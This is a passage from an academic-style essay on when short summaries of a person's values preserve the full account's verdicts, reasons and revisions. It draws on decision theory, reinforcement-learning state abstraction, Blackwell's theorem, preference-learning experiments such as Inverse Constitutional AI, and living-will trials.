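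Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model further trained on text by or about the patient. This could include her emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. They also suggest games in which people repeatedly choose between options that trade one value against another. The predictor might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not. It would also try to predict how certain she was and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

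The proposal is still at an early stage. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that other researchers have built a preliminary version using somewhat different methods, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That is at least as accurate as relatives are typically estimated to be, but many predictions are still wrong. The ethical objection would apply even if every prediction were correct.

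Some critics think personal data are not enough. Starke and Jox argued that respecting a patient requires grasping the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which comes from knowing her and her story, and that a language model can't do this. They later helped build the preliminary version. Earp and colleagues reply that it depends on what we mean by understanding, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. The reply seems fair for some preferences, since a patient may simply hate tubes and have no chain of reasoning to reconstruct.

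*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* raises the different objection that even a prediction from very detailed personal data is still an inference. The patient hasn't formed the preference, reflected on it and authorised others to act on it. Better data can't remove this difference, but the patient sometimes can. Earp and colleagues report that Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor to draft instructions while she can still approve or change them. Once she has done so, doctors have her own decision to follow.

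Suppose two predictors both produce the summary "Stop tube feeding", one from a survey of strangers and the other from S's letters to her sister. John and Sharadin's objection applies far more strongly to the survey-based summary, though the two are identical and neither gives reasons. The objection must therefore concern where the verdict came from. Adding reasons to the survey-based summary wouldn't help, because that predictor has no information about S's own reasons, and inventing plausible ones would make the summary worse.

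Ines's situation also differs from S's in two ways. First, her account describes what would be good for her, whereas a predictor predicts what she would choose. If she considered only her father and her friends, she would stay in nursing, and a perfect predictor would predict that, even though C is better for her. Second, Ines is awake and able to refuse, so an adviser who tells her "C" leaves the decision to her, but doctors who act on a prediction about S make the decision for S.

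One point from the medical debate does apply to Ines. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that patients may care how others identify their preferences and make decisions for them, as well as which treatment they get. Ines may likewise want to hear the reasons before a recommendation. An adviser who knew this and sent her only "C" would treat her badly, even if his summary was true to the account.

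So a correct verdict may fail to respect someone because of the evidence behind it or how other people use it. Neither problem makes a verdict-only summary unfaithful, but leaving out the evidence can make the summary less useful. S's relatives would need to know whether a prediction came from a survey or from her letters before deciding how much weight to give it.

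## How many later choices a summary must serve

So far Ines has had to choose once, from three jobs. Suppose that a week after she reads her summary, the university in her own town offers her a part-time research post, option D. It scores 5 for time with her father, 6 for absorbing work, and 1 each for sleep, friends and money. Its total of 14 is higher than those of the other three. Ines knows the town and has talked to the laboratory, so she can judge roughly what the job would be like. The table shows how each summary would lead her to rank it.

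| What Ines has read | A | B | C | D | Place of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole account | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | First |
| "C, then B, then A" | – | – | – | – | Unknown |
| Sleep only | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Behind C, level with B |
| Father and work | 7 | 8 | 7 | 11 | First |
| Father, work and sleep | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | First |

The father-and-work summary misranked the original menu by putting the research post abroad first. It ranks D correctly because D's strengths happen to lie in those two rows. Another new job might score 5 on each of them and 0 on the rest. Its total of 10 would be the lowest, but Ines, using this summary, would rank it above A, B and C.

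How much an adviser can leave out therefore depends on which later choices the summary has to serve. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proved several results that make this more precise.

### One choice, known in advance

The adviser can leave out the most when he knows exactly which choice Ines will face. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who decides what information a receiver will get before she acts. They call his messages *straightforward* if each one recommends an action and she always follows it. They prove that the sender can expect to do as well with straightforward messages as with any others.

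To see why, suppose Ines's account could have come out in a thousand equally likely ways, and C would be best in four hundred of them. If she hears only "C", she knows her account is one of the four hundred. C is best in each of those, so it is also best on average, and finding out which one she has would not change her choice.

The theorem requires the receiver to know what system the sender is using, start from the same beliefs as the sender, and revise them as probability theory requires. It also requires that the sender be unable to hide or distort a result once he has it. It describes the sender's gain, which may be very different from the receiver's.

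Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge knows how he designed it, so she can infer that an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. At even odds she has no reason to prefer either verdict, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor wants. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, half of whom are innocent. She decides correctly 70 per cent of the time, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without evidence.

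So a recommendation gives Ines everything she needs for one known choice if her adviser wants what is best for her. But it doesn't tell her whether D is better than C. "C" is the right recommendation for all four hundred accounts in which C beats A and B, and D may beat C in some of those accounts but not in others.

### Ranking every option she might meet

An adviser who expects new options could rank every job that Ines might ever be offered. Ines would then look for the highest-ranked job among those available to her. This works only if the order of two jobs never depends on what else is available.

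Sen's polite dinner guest breaks this rule, because she may take the medium piece of cake only if there is a bigger one on the plate. One reply is to describe the options more fully, so that "the medium piece beside a larger one" and "the medium piece beside a smaller one" are different options. Dietrich and List think this is problematic. If an option's description includes the whole menu, each option can occur on only one menu, and any pattern of choices will fit some ranking. Such a ranking would also be useless to Ines, because nothing she learned about one menu would apply to the next.

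Something similar can happen with a person's own good. Suppose D were a worse job than it is, with a total of 11, while teaching (C) still had 13. Adding D to the menu could still change which job is best for Ines, because she might find it painful to give up research when she could have done it near her father. If that regret takes 2 points off teaching and nursing whenever D is available, teaching falls to 11 and the research post abroad, with 12, becomes the best option, even though neither job has changed. A summary could cover both menus with one sentence about the regret, but not with a single ranking.

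### What many rankings reveal about the weights

If the order of two options never depends on which other options are available, and the weights of the reasons simply add together, a large set of rankings contains much more information than it seems to. This is the central idea of *conjoint measurement*, a theory that the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out in 1964.

Suppose two jobs differ only in how many evenings a week Ines sees her father and how many hours she sleeps. The account ranks 2 evenings and 6 hours level with 1 evening and 7 hours, so the second evening must be worth as much as the seventh hour of sleep. If the account also ranks 3 evenings and 6 hours level with 2 evenings and 7 hours, the third evening is worth as much as the seventh hour too, and so as much as the second evening. Somebody could continue like this and mark out both scales in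 steps of equal value without asking how much anything is worth.

The rankings determine the scores except for the size of a step and the starting point of each scale. Doubling all the scores, or adding 5 to every job's score for sleep, would not change any ranking. By contrast, trillions of different tables fit the single ranking "C, then B, then A".

The method needs a varied set of options. If every job near Ines's father is also near her friends, no ranking of real jobs will show how much of the benefit comes from him and how much from them. It fails too if an evening with her father is worth more when she has slept, because then no fixed weights fit the rankings. Somebody also has to list the reasons first. The rankings could determine the weight of time with her father without showing whether it counts because she enjoys it or because she wants it.

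This weakens one argument for the bare verdict, that it is short. Suppose the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 8, except for money, which goes up to 3. There are then 26,244 possible combinations, and a complete ranking would need a line for each. The adviser could get the same verdicts from five scales and the instruction to add up the scores. Once a summary has to serve many choices, the shortest way to preserve the verdicts is to state the reasons and their weights.

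### Choices that lead to other choices

Some choices matter mainly because they affect what a person can choose next. The same is true in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Programmers often use *state abstraction*, which treats several situations as one so that the program has less to learn.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a small example in which an abstraction that records only the best action in each situation leads a program to a worse choice. The program starts with two possible actions. One earns 1 point immediately but leads to a situation where it can earn at most 1 more. The other earns nothing immediately but leads to a situation where it can earn 3. The same action is best in both later situations, so the abstraction treats them as the same. Both first actions then appear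 to lead to the same situation, with one earning an extra point. The program learns to take that one and gets 2 points instead of 3.

Ines could make this mistake with two teacher-training courses. One pays a bursary worth 1 point to her and leads to a permanent post worth 1. The other pays no bursary but leads to a permanent post worth 3. "When they offer you the post, accept it" is good advice on either course. But if that is all she knows about what comes afterwards, she will pick the course with the bursary.

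The remedy is to keep the value of the best action as well as the action itself. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares several abstractions for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of problems like these. It draws on proofs in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006). If an abstraction keeps only the best action, standard planning and learning methods can settle on bad behaviour, but if it also keeps that action's value, planning gives the best behaviour. In that case, a common learning method may never reach stable value estimates, but the action it rates highest is still a best one.

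A toy world in the same paper shows what each abstraction can leave out. Four variables describe each situation: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The program needs only one coordinate to preserve the best action, both coordinates to preserve that action's value as well, and both coordinates plus the colour to preserve the value of every action. It never needs the counter. Although the single coordinate is enough to identify the best action, planning with it goes wrong.

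A detail can also become important only later. In Jong and Stone's other example, a simulated taxi with 500 possible situations, the passenger's destination makes no difference until the driver has picked her up. Jong and Stone deal with this by offering each simplification as an extra action, which the program can learn to avoid wherever it gives bad results. Ines has less chance to learn by trial and error, since she won't train as a teacher twice. An adviser who knows she will have to compare this menu with another should at least tell her how good C is.

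### Every possible choice

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information, which he called an "experiment", is at least as good as another for every choice that anyone could face. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one experiment more informative than another if, for every decision, any expected result someone can get with the second is also possible with the first. He proved that this is true whenever the first can be used to reproduce the second, perhaps with added randomness. At the time, he could prove the converse only for cases with two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he proved the equivalence without requiring a finite number of outcomes.

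*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states Blackwell's theorem in terms of *garbling*. A garbling of a source is a noisier version of it. The theorem is that everyone, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, would do at least as well with one source as with another if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

A summary is a garbling of the account, because the adviser writes it from the account without looking at the world again. It can therefore never be more useful than the account to an ideal reader with unlimited time. It is as useful as the account for every choice only if a reader could recover from the summary alone everything the account reveals about the facts that matter.

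We can adapt a numerical example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) for Ines. Suppose a school is equally likely to be well or badly run. The account contains reports on it from two former teachers, each of whom is independently right three times out of four. The summary includes only the first report.

If Ines would gain 1 point by joining a well-run school and lose 1 by joining a badly run one, the second report doesn't help her. If it agrees with the first, she does what she would have done anyway, and if it disagrees, the odds are even again and joining is no better or worse than not joining. The second report does matter if she can also buy a flat beside the school, which would gain her 1 point if the school is well run and lose her 5 if it isn't. She should buy only if the chance that it is well run is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. One good report raises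 the chance to 75 per cent, and two raise it to 90. If she saw only the first report, she would never buy, even when both teachers had praised the school.

The adviser could still shorten the account without loss by writing "two good reports", "one good and one bad" or "two bad". This omits which teacher said what, but because the two are equally reliable, knowing that could not affect any choice that depends on how the school is run.

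Most cuts are less safe. The account's details of her father's bad winters have little to do with teaching, but would matter if Ines were choosing a flat for him. Limiting her to choices with few options doesn't necessarily make a cut safer. Blackwell's later paper also compares sources on problems with a limited number of possible decisions, and finds that this is equivalent to the full comparison when there are only two states of the world. Both of Ines's choices about the school were yes-or-no, and she still needed the second report for one of them.

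Blackwell's theorem also leaves many pairs of summaries unranked. A summary of how absorbing each job would be is better for some choices than a summary of how much sleep Ines would get, but worse for others. Neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense, so the adviser can't choose between them without some idea of what Ines will have to decide.

### Limiting the damage

A summary that is slightly worse than the account for some choices may still be good enough. Researchers on state abstraction faced a similar problem. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate abstractions because exact methods merge only identical situations, so they don't help where no two situations are exactly alike.

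Ines can easily work out how many points she could lose by leaving a reason out of her summary. Suppose the summary gives every reason except money, which never scores above 3. If she chooses the option that scores best on the other four, money can put another option ahead by at most 3 points. This limit holds for any menu, including one with options nobody has thought of yet.

The adviser can use this to decide which reasons to keep, and they won't always be the ones that decide the present choice. Her friends are the deciding reason in the original choice, because without them B beats C. But if they could never score above 2, leaving them out could never lose her more than 2 points. Time with her father can differ by 6 points between jobs on the original menu alone. So the adviser has a good reason to mention her friends if the summary has to serve only that menu, but he should mention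 her father if it has to last for years and has room for only one of the two.

### Small worlds

Even the full table for Ines is a rough description of her future. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), called such simplified descriptions *small worlds*. A small world ignores some of the differences between possible states of a larger one. The table lists "Ines teaches nearby" as a definite outcome, but it is a gamble, since her father might recover or get worse. Savage wanted to know when reasoning about the small world will give the same answer as reasoning about the larger one.

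Suppose her father is equally likely to get worse or recover, and time with him matters more if he gets worse. Time with him scores 10, 0 and 7 for A, B and C if he gets worse, and 2, 0 and 1 if he recovers. The other four rows stay the same.

| Her father | A: nursing | B: research | C: teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets worse | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| Recovers | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 11 | 12 | 13 |

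The averages are the totals in Ines's original table. If she has to choose now, she can rely on that table and ignore the two cases behind it, but only because the adviser averaged the two cases. If the chance of her father's recovery is 60 per cent, the averages are 10.2, 12 and 12.4, so teaching is still best. An adviser who described only the likelier case, in which he recovers, would recommend the research post.

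The original table also stops being enough if Ines can wait until spring for news of her father before she decides. She should then teach if he gets worse and go abroad if he recovers, which gives her an average of 14 points instead of 13. The average scores alone don't show that waiting would help, so relying on them is harmless only if she chooses today.

Savage did not think that anyone could give complete rules for choosing a small world, which he regarded as partly a matter of judgement and experience. But the example suggests that the adviser should ask whether Ines might learn the difference between two cases before she has to act. If she might, and the best option differs between them, he should keep the two cases separate.

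### Where the three standards meet

For many purposes, learning a new fact about a job is the same as being offered a different job. If the teaching post turns out to include night duties, Ines is choosing between A, B and a new option that scores 4, 3, 0, 2 and 1. A summary that ranked every possible option would already cover this case. So the more choices a summary must serve, the closer the verdict-preserving standard comes to requiring most of what the revision-preserving standard does. If the weights add up, a summary that meets either standard also conveys the weights of the reasons, since the rankings determine the weights and listing the weights is the shortest way to state the rankings.

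But some facts change how much a feature of a job is worth. A doctor might discover that Ines has a heart condition that makes lost sleep dangerous. A job that leaves her six hours' sleep would then be much worse for her, though the job itself hadn't changed. She could not work out how to respond from a ranking made before the diagnosis, even if it covered every job. A revision-preserving summary would have to let her work this out, if the diagnosis is among the facts she might learn.

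The reason-preserving standard falls short of the other two because it requires only the main reasons. News about her friends could change the original verdict, and a choice between two teaching posts might also depend on how close they are to her friends.

The standards can also give different results when Ines has help with every choice. Suppose her summary reads "C for now; phone me if you get another offer or any news", and the adviser always gives her the account's verdict. As long as he answers the phone, she will correctly rank every menu and respond to every new fact, but she might never find out that her father had anything to do with it.

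## Experiments on whether readers of a summary choose as the full account would

The simplest way to test a summary is to compare its readers' choices with the full account's verdict. Researchers have run similar tests with restaurant reviews, chatbot answers, films, moral dilemmas and living wills. None of these tests was designed to compare the three standards, so we have to infer from each test's design which standard it applies.

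### Sentences that lead to the same prediction

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, proposed choosing sentences for a summary by their effect on a particular decision. For example, a doctor judging a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer may have many medical notes to read. An ordinary summary might mention an irrelevant knee injury, while a program that looked only for sentences about the pancreas would miss the patient's smoking, which affects the risk.

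They tried this on restaurant reviews from the website Yelp. The full text for each restaurant was its first ten reviews, and the task was to predict its average rating after fifty. They trained a language model to make this prediction from all ten reviews, using part of a collection of 18,112 restaurants. A second program, DecSum, then built each summary one sentence at a time, looking for the sentences that gave the lowest value of

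*L*(*S*) = α log |*f*(*S*) − *f*(*X*)| + β log *W*(*S*, *X*) + γ *D*(*S*).

Here *X* is the full text, *S* is the summary, *f* is the rating the model predicts from a text, and α, β and γ weight the terms.

- The first term is low when the model predicts nearly the same rating from the summary as from all ten reviews.
- For the second, the model predicts a rating from every sentence on its own. *W* measures how far the spread of these ratings in the summary differs from their spread in the full text.
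- *D* is high when the sentences in the summary repeat one another.

The first term is a mathematical version of the verdict-preserving standard. Hsu and Tan say they don't mind whether the model relied on the chosen sentences, as long as those sentences lead to the same prediction.

The second term, *W*, guards against something like the sleep-only summary. Suppose reviewers loved a restaurant's food and hated its service, and the model predicts 3.5 stars. A single lukewarm sentence about the car park might also produce 3.5, which would be enough to satisfy the first term. With the second term, the summary needs some enthusiastic sentences and some angry ones. DecSum picks its first sentence by this term alone, so that it doesn't simply choose the sentence that comes closest to the right rating. But *W* doesn't measure what a sentence is about. One positive and one negative sentence about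 the curtains could satisfy it, so it doesn't make the summary reason-preserving.

With all three terms in use, the mean squared gap between the prediction from the summary and the prediction from the full text was 0.0005 for DecSum. It was between 0.34 and 0.37 for methods that looked only at the text, and 0.44 and 0.54 for methods that pick out the sentences that best explain a model's prediction. In stars, the typical gap was about 0.02 for DecSum and 0.6 for the text-only methods. DecSum had an advantage because it used the full-text prediction for each restaurant to choose sentences, but an adviser who has read the whole account has the same advantage. DecSum's summaries scored lower for grammar and coherence than those of some other methods, as we might expect when sentences are chosen for their effect on a number.

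Hsu and Tan then tested the summaries on people. Each participant read short summaries of two restaurants in the same city and guessed which would have the higher average rating after fifty reviews. The two restaurants had the same average rating over their first ten reviews, but their true ratings differed by at least one star. Participants who read DecSum's summaries were right 54.7 per cent of the time, significantly better than chance. The figures for random sentences and two other methods were 50.7, 49.7 and 48.8 per cent, none distinguishable from guessing.

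Each figure comes from 600 guesses. If the guesses are independent, two equally good methods would differ by four percentage points or more about one time in six. So the experiment shows that DecSum's summaries helped people guess, but not that they helped more than randomly picked sentences would have.

The model did far better than people with the same summaries. It picked the right restaurant in 85.5 per cent of the pairs from DecSum's summaries, the same as from the full reviews. The summaries therefore preserved the verdict for the model but lost most of it for people. Someone who cared only about choosing correctly would have done better with the model's predicted ratings than with the summaries, because picking the higher-rated restaurant would have made them right as often as the model. But Hsu and Tan wanted to support people's own judgement, and giving them the answer would have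 defeated that purpose.

The human test also doesn't separate faithfulness from correctness, because Hsu and Tan scored people against the restaurants' later ratings. A reader who reached the full-text verdict every time would still have been wrong on 14.5 per cent of the pairs. Nobody in the main experiment read all ten reviews, which people in the pilot studies had found overwhelming, so we can't tell what the participants would have chosen from the full text.

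### Working back from choices to principles

Developers often train chatbots on large collections of comparisons, in each of which somebody has read two answers to the same request and picked the better one. The collections record the choices without the reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover a short list of principles from them. The title refers to constitutional AI, a method in which developers write down principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by them. The inverse problem is to find the constitution *c* that gives the highest value of

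agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)), with at most *n* principles in *c*.

*p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*ₘ(*c*) for the choices a language model makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match.

To find such a list, a language model generates principles, such as "select the more polite output", that would explain individual comparisons. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the program discards principles that rarely apply or that get more choices wrong than right. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong.

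In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues tested whether their program could recover rules they had made up: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The lists it produced often closely matched the rules. This is the closest any study in this group comes to checking stated reasons against a known account. However, the researchers judged the match by reading the lists, and their numerical score measured only agreement with the choices. With ten comparisons for each rule, the experiment also provided little evidence about choices where the rules conflict, such as between a green dog and a blue cat.

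For a harder test, they used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They derived a constitution, or list of principles, from 65 comparisons and tested it on another 65. Language models already tend to share the judges' preferences, which makes it hard to tell how much a constitution contributes, so the researchers also ran the experiment with every choice reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. In a larger version, with 324 comparisons for each stage, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

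Tests of summaries of a person's good could usefully reverse the choices too, because a summary's value is clearest when the reader would otherwise have chosen something else, as Ines would if she thought only about her father and her friends. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices, although it had the same lists to follow. Both models are now well out of date, but their results again show that a text that works for one reader can fail for another.

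Findeis and colleagues used new comparisons for the test, so they were testing a demanding form of the verdict-preserving standard, in which the summary has to serve choices that its writer hasn't seen. Reasons matter here only as a means of predicting choices, so a principle that predicts them belongs in the summary whether or not any of the judges had it in mind. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their lists lose information and that a different list might have done as well.

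### One list of principles and several ways to use it

A reader of a list of principles still has to decide how to combine them, as with a bare list of Ines's reasons. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between principles and choices. It uses the term *executor* for whatever turns the principles into a choice, which could be a language model or a simple rule such as a majority vote.

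Ines's table shows how much the executor can matter. Suppose four readers all know her five reasons and which job each favours, but combine them differently.

| How the reader combines the reasons | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Adds up the weights, as the account does | C, B, A |
| Goes by work alone, because it matters most | B, C, A |
| Goes by her father alone, because he matters most | A, C, B |
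| Counts how many reasons favour each of two jobs | C beats B, B beats A, but C and A tie |

All four readers could say truthfully that they had followed the summary's list of reasons.

Clifford and colleagues measured the effect with six language models and three collections of comparisons. They kept each list of principles fixed and changed the executor, which combines the principles to make a choice. A language model and a majority vote made the same choice 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. So on roughly a quarter of the comparisons, the choice depended on the method of combining the principles.

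They then improved the lists by dropping weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones using examples that each had got right or wrong. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4 per cent. The margins of error are about four points either way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The table gives the share of the original choices that each executor reproduced on new comparisons.

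| Executor | Original principles | Improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The majority vote almost caught up with the language model once the principles were clearer. Clifford and colleagues think the model had led earlier because it could fill gaps in vague principles with its own preferences, while a majority vote can use only what each principle implies about a comparison. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore have come from the model and not from the list. Similarly, if Ines picks the right job after reading a vague summary, she may have relied mostly on what she already knew about herself.

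The individual principles improved more than the lists did. The rewritten principles tended to apply to more comparisons and were somewhat more accurate, but the language model's overall score went up by only one point. An accurate principle can add nothing if another principle on the list already covers the same cases.

Clifford and colleagues also found that lists with different content could reproduce the choices about equally well. We would expect some of this, since Dietrich and List proved that theories with the same verdicts can differ on what matters. A simpler explanation is that the lists get a third of the choices wrong, and two mediocre lists can easily score about the same. Either way, a good score doesn't show that a list contains the reasons people had.

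When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time. Clifford and colleagues take the disagreements to show real differences in interpretation. But much of this may be inconsistency, since the same model asked twice gave the same judgement only 80.5 per cent of the time.

They also prove how large a summary can become if an adviser replaces the weights with a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A chart that exactly reproduces a majority vote among *d* principles, where *d* is odd, needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) end points, or 32,768 for 31 principles. A chart that follows the first principle that applies needs only 2*d* + 1, or 63. Flow charts therefore suit accounts in which one reason takes priority over the rest. They suit Ines poorly, because teaching wins through several modest advantages that add up.

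### Letting people correct the stated reasons

People could also inspect the reasons and object to the wrong ones. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system for this in *From Weights to Words*. It addresses the difficulty of inferring reasons from choices when any two options differ in many ways. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, most of us would guess that she wanted small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet could explain her choice equally well in a statistical model.

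Their system prompts a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs. The model condenses these reasons into about ten dimensions with plain names. For films, the dimensions include emotional depth, humour and the intensity of the action, and for moral dilemmas they include privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. The system then places each option on every dimension, so that one weight per dimension can describe a person's preferences in terms she can read.

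The ten dimensions capture only about 15 per cent of the variation in how a language model represents the options. Yet they predicted people's choices at least as well as ten dimensions chosen to capture as much of it as possible. This is encouraging for anyone writing a short summary, since it suggests that most of the differences between two films have little to do with which one a person wants to see.

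Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Everyone made twenty choices, and one group did nothing else. The others saw three inferences after each choice, such as that they like emotional films. Some could keep or remove each inference, and the rest could move it along a five-point scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". To measure accuracy, the researchers predicted each of a person's choices from the other nineteen.

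| Change to the system | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| People keep or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| People adjust inferences on a five-point scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The first row compares two systems that learned from choices alone. The other rows show how editing affected the system with named dimensions. All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not.

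At the end, the people who had edited inferences compared two profiles of themselves, one based on their choices and edits and the other on their choices alone. Each profile listed the dimensions they seemed to favour most and least. On average, every group preferred the profile that used the edits, and the preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. They also rated its predictions higher, even the group that had kept or removed inferences about films, whose edits hadn't made the predictions any more accurate.

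Two details of the design make this result harder to interpret. The researchers calculated the accuracy figures with settings they tuned after the experiment, but participants judged profiles made with the earlier settings. The profiles also included what people had just said about themselves, and people may well like a description better when they have helped to write it. The result shows that people can approve of a profile even when its predictions are less accurate, but not that they prefer false profiles. Hsu and Tan's experiment gave a weaker hint of this. Sixteen participants strongly agreed that summaries from one of the methods that did no better than chance had helped them decide, compared with twelve for DecSum.

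Of these experiments, the one by Wojtowicz and colleagues comes closest to having readers check the reasons one by one, but the readers checked them against their own opinions. If Ines had stopped noticing her lost sleep, she would probably remove "values sleep" from her profile. Removing it might make the profile a better predictor of her choices but a worse summary of what is good for her.

The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more. That matters for large decisions such as changing careers, which people make far less often than they pick films. If choices are scarce, asking people for their reasons is probably worth the effort.

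### Living wills

A living will, or advance directive, is a document in which a patient says how she wants doctors to treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. A relative or doctor may then have to work out from a few pages what she would have wanted in a situation she never quite described. Unlike a summary for Ines, a living will is for somebody else to use, and it records what the patient wants, which may differ from what is good for her. But a real reader may have to act on it, and researchers can ask the patient whether that reader got her wishes right.

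Some advance directives list which treatments the patient would accept in particular situations, while others describe what she values and leave the reader to draw the conclusions. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) reports a trial that compared the two. The participants were 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the people they had chosen to decide for them, mostly spouses and children. These surrogates had to predict whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine illnesses.

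The researchers divided the pairs at random into five groups. In one, the surrogates saw no directive. In the others, they read one of the two kinds of directive, and either discussed it with the patient or didn't. None of the four combinations made the surrogates significantly more accurate for any treatment or illness. But among pairs in which the patient had never written a directive before, discussion made surrogates feel that they understood the patient better and made them more comfortable with their role.

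Neither kind of directive had a detectable effect, so the trial can't show whether verdicts or reasons communicate better. But it does test more than one verdict for each patient. Each illness is like a set of facts one could learn, and a surrogate who judged the patient's wishes correctly for all nine illnesses would know how those wishes change with her condition. In that respect the trial tests a modest form of the revision-preserving standard, with the patient's own answers in place of the full account.

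The surrogates may already have known most of what the directives could tell them, though they can't have known everything. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, found that surrogates match patients' choices only about 68 per cent of the time. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (2000), by Smucker, Houts and colleagues, found that assuming each patient holds the most common preference works just as well. The patient preference predictors described earlier rely on the same kind of pattern.

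Part of the shortfall may arise because patients' own answers change. In several studies, about 70 to 77 per cent of people's preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same when researchers asked again months or years later. A surrogate who had memorised the first set of answers would get about 23 to 30 per cent of the second set wrong. In one study, only a fifth of the people whose preferences had changed were aware of the change.

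Patients can also be badly informed. Researchers in another study questioned 43 patients who had discussed mechanical ventilation with their doctors. None had a good understanding of it, and two thirds didn't know that people on ventilators generally can't talk. If one of these patients said she would want a ventilator and her husband predicted that answer, a trial like Ditto's would count his prediction as a success, even though she might have refused if she had known she couldn't speak to him. Researchers can't tell whether such a prediction reflects the patient's values or her misunderstanding unless they give her the missing facts and ask her again.

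Other trials have mostly concentrated on conversation. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes an experiment by Matheis-Kraft and Roberto, in which thirty older women discussed their values with the people who might have to decide for them. On 27 of 30 hypothetical medical decisions, these pairs did not agree significantly more often than thirty control pairs. Chance alone would produce one or two positive results in thirty tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the other three decisions are weak evidence that the discussions helped. In surveys, families who have already talked about treatment often agree more, but they may have known one another well to begin with, so randomised trials are better evidence.

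In a later trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, a doctor went through the directive with patients and their caregivers together. Agreement stayed the same or improved on all twelve questions, while in the control group it improved on three and fell on six. This is encouraging, but the improvements weren't statistically significant. Some small studies of longer, facilitated conversations have reported that surrogates understood patients better afterwards, so enough conversation may well help. There is much weaker evidence that a written directive alone helps a close relative predict a patient's preferences.

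Doctors might be better readers to test, because they usually know less about the patient and have to get more from the text. *Accuracy of a Decision Aid for Advance Care Planning* (Levi, Heverley and Green, 2011) reports a pilot study in which nineteen patients used a computer program to produce a directive. The study aimed to see whether doctors could translate these directives into the treatment decisions the patients wanted.

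*SpezPat*, a randomised pilot trial with lung cancer patients, compared an ordinary directive with one written around the disease and its likely complications. Patients completed their directives and then said which treatment they would want in nine medical scenarios. The researchers checked whether doctors could reach the same decisions from the documents. Writing the directive around a known disease is a sensible way to choose which learnable facts to cover, because the course of the disease limits what the patient is likely to face.

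### What the experiments measure

The studies differ in what takes the place of the full account, and in who has to use the short version.

| Study | In place of the full account | Reader | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Tan | Ten restaurant reviews | A language model, then people | The same predicted rating, then the restaurant with the better later rating |
| Findeis and colleagues | Choices between chatbot answers | A language model | The same choices on new comparisons |
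| Clifford and colleagues | Choices between chatbot answers | A language model or a fixed rule | The same choices, and agreement between executors |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | A person's own choices | A statistical model, then the person | Correct predictions, and the person's approval |
| Ditto | A patient's stated wishes | A close relative | Correct predictions in nine illnesses |

Most of the scores measure whether the reader's choice or prediction matches, which is understandable because choices are easier to compare than reasons. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about the verdict-preserving standard than about the other two. Only Findeis and colleagues, who used made-up rules, and Wojtowicz and colleagues, who used editable inferences, compared the stated reasons with anything besides choices. For the revision-preserving standard, the best evidence apart from Ditto's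 trial comes from the studies of whether explanations help readers predict a language model's answers to altered questions.

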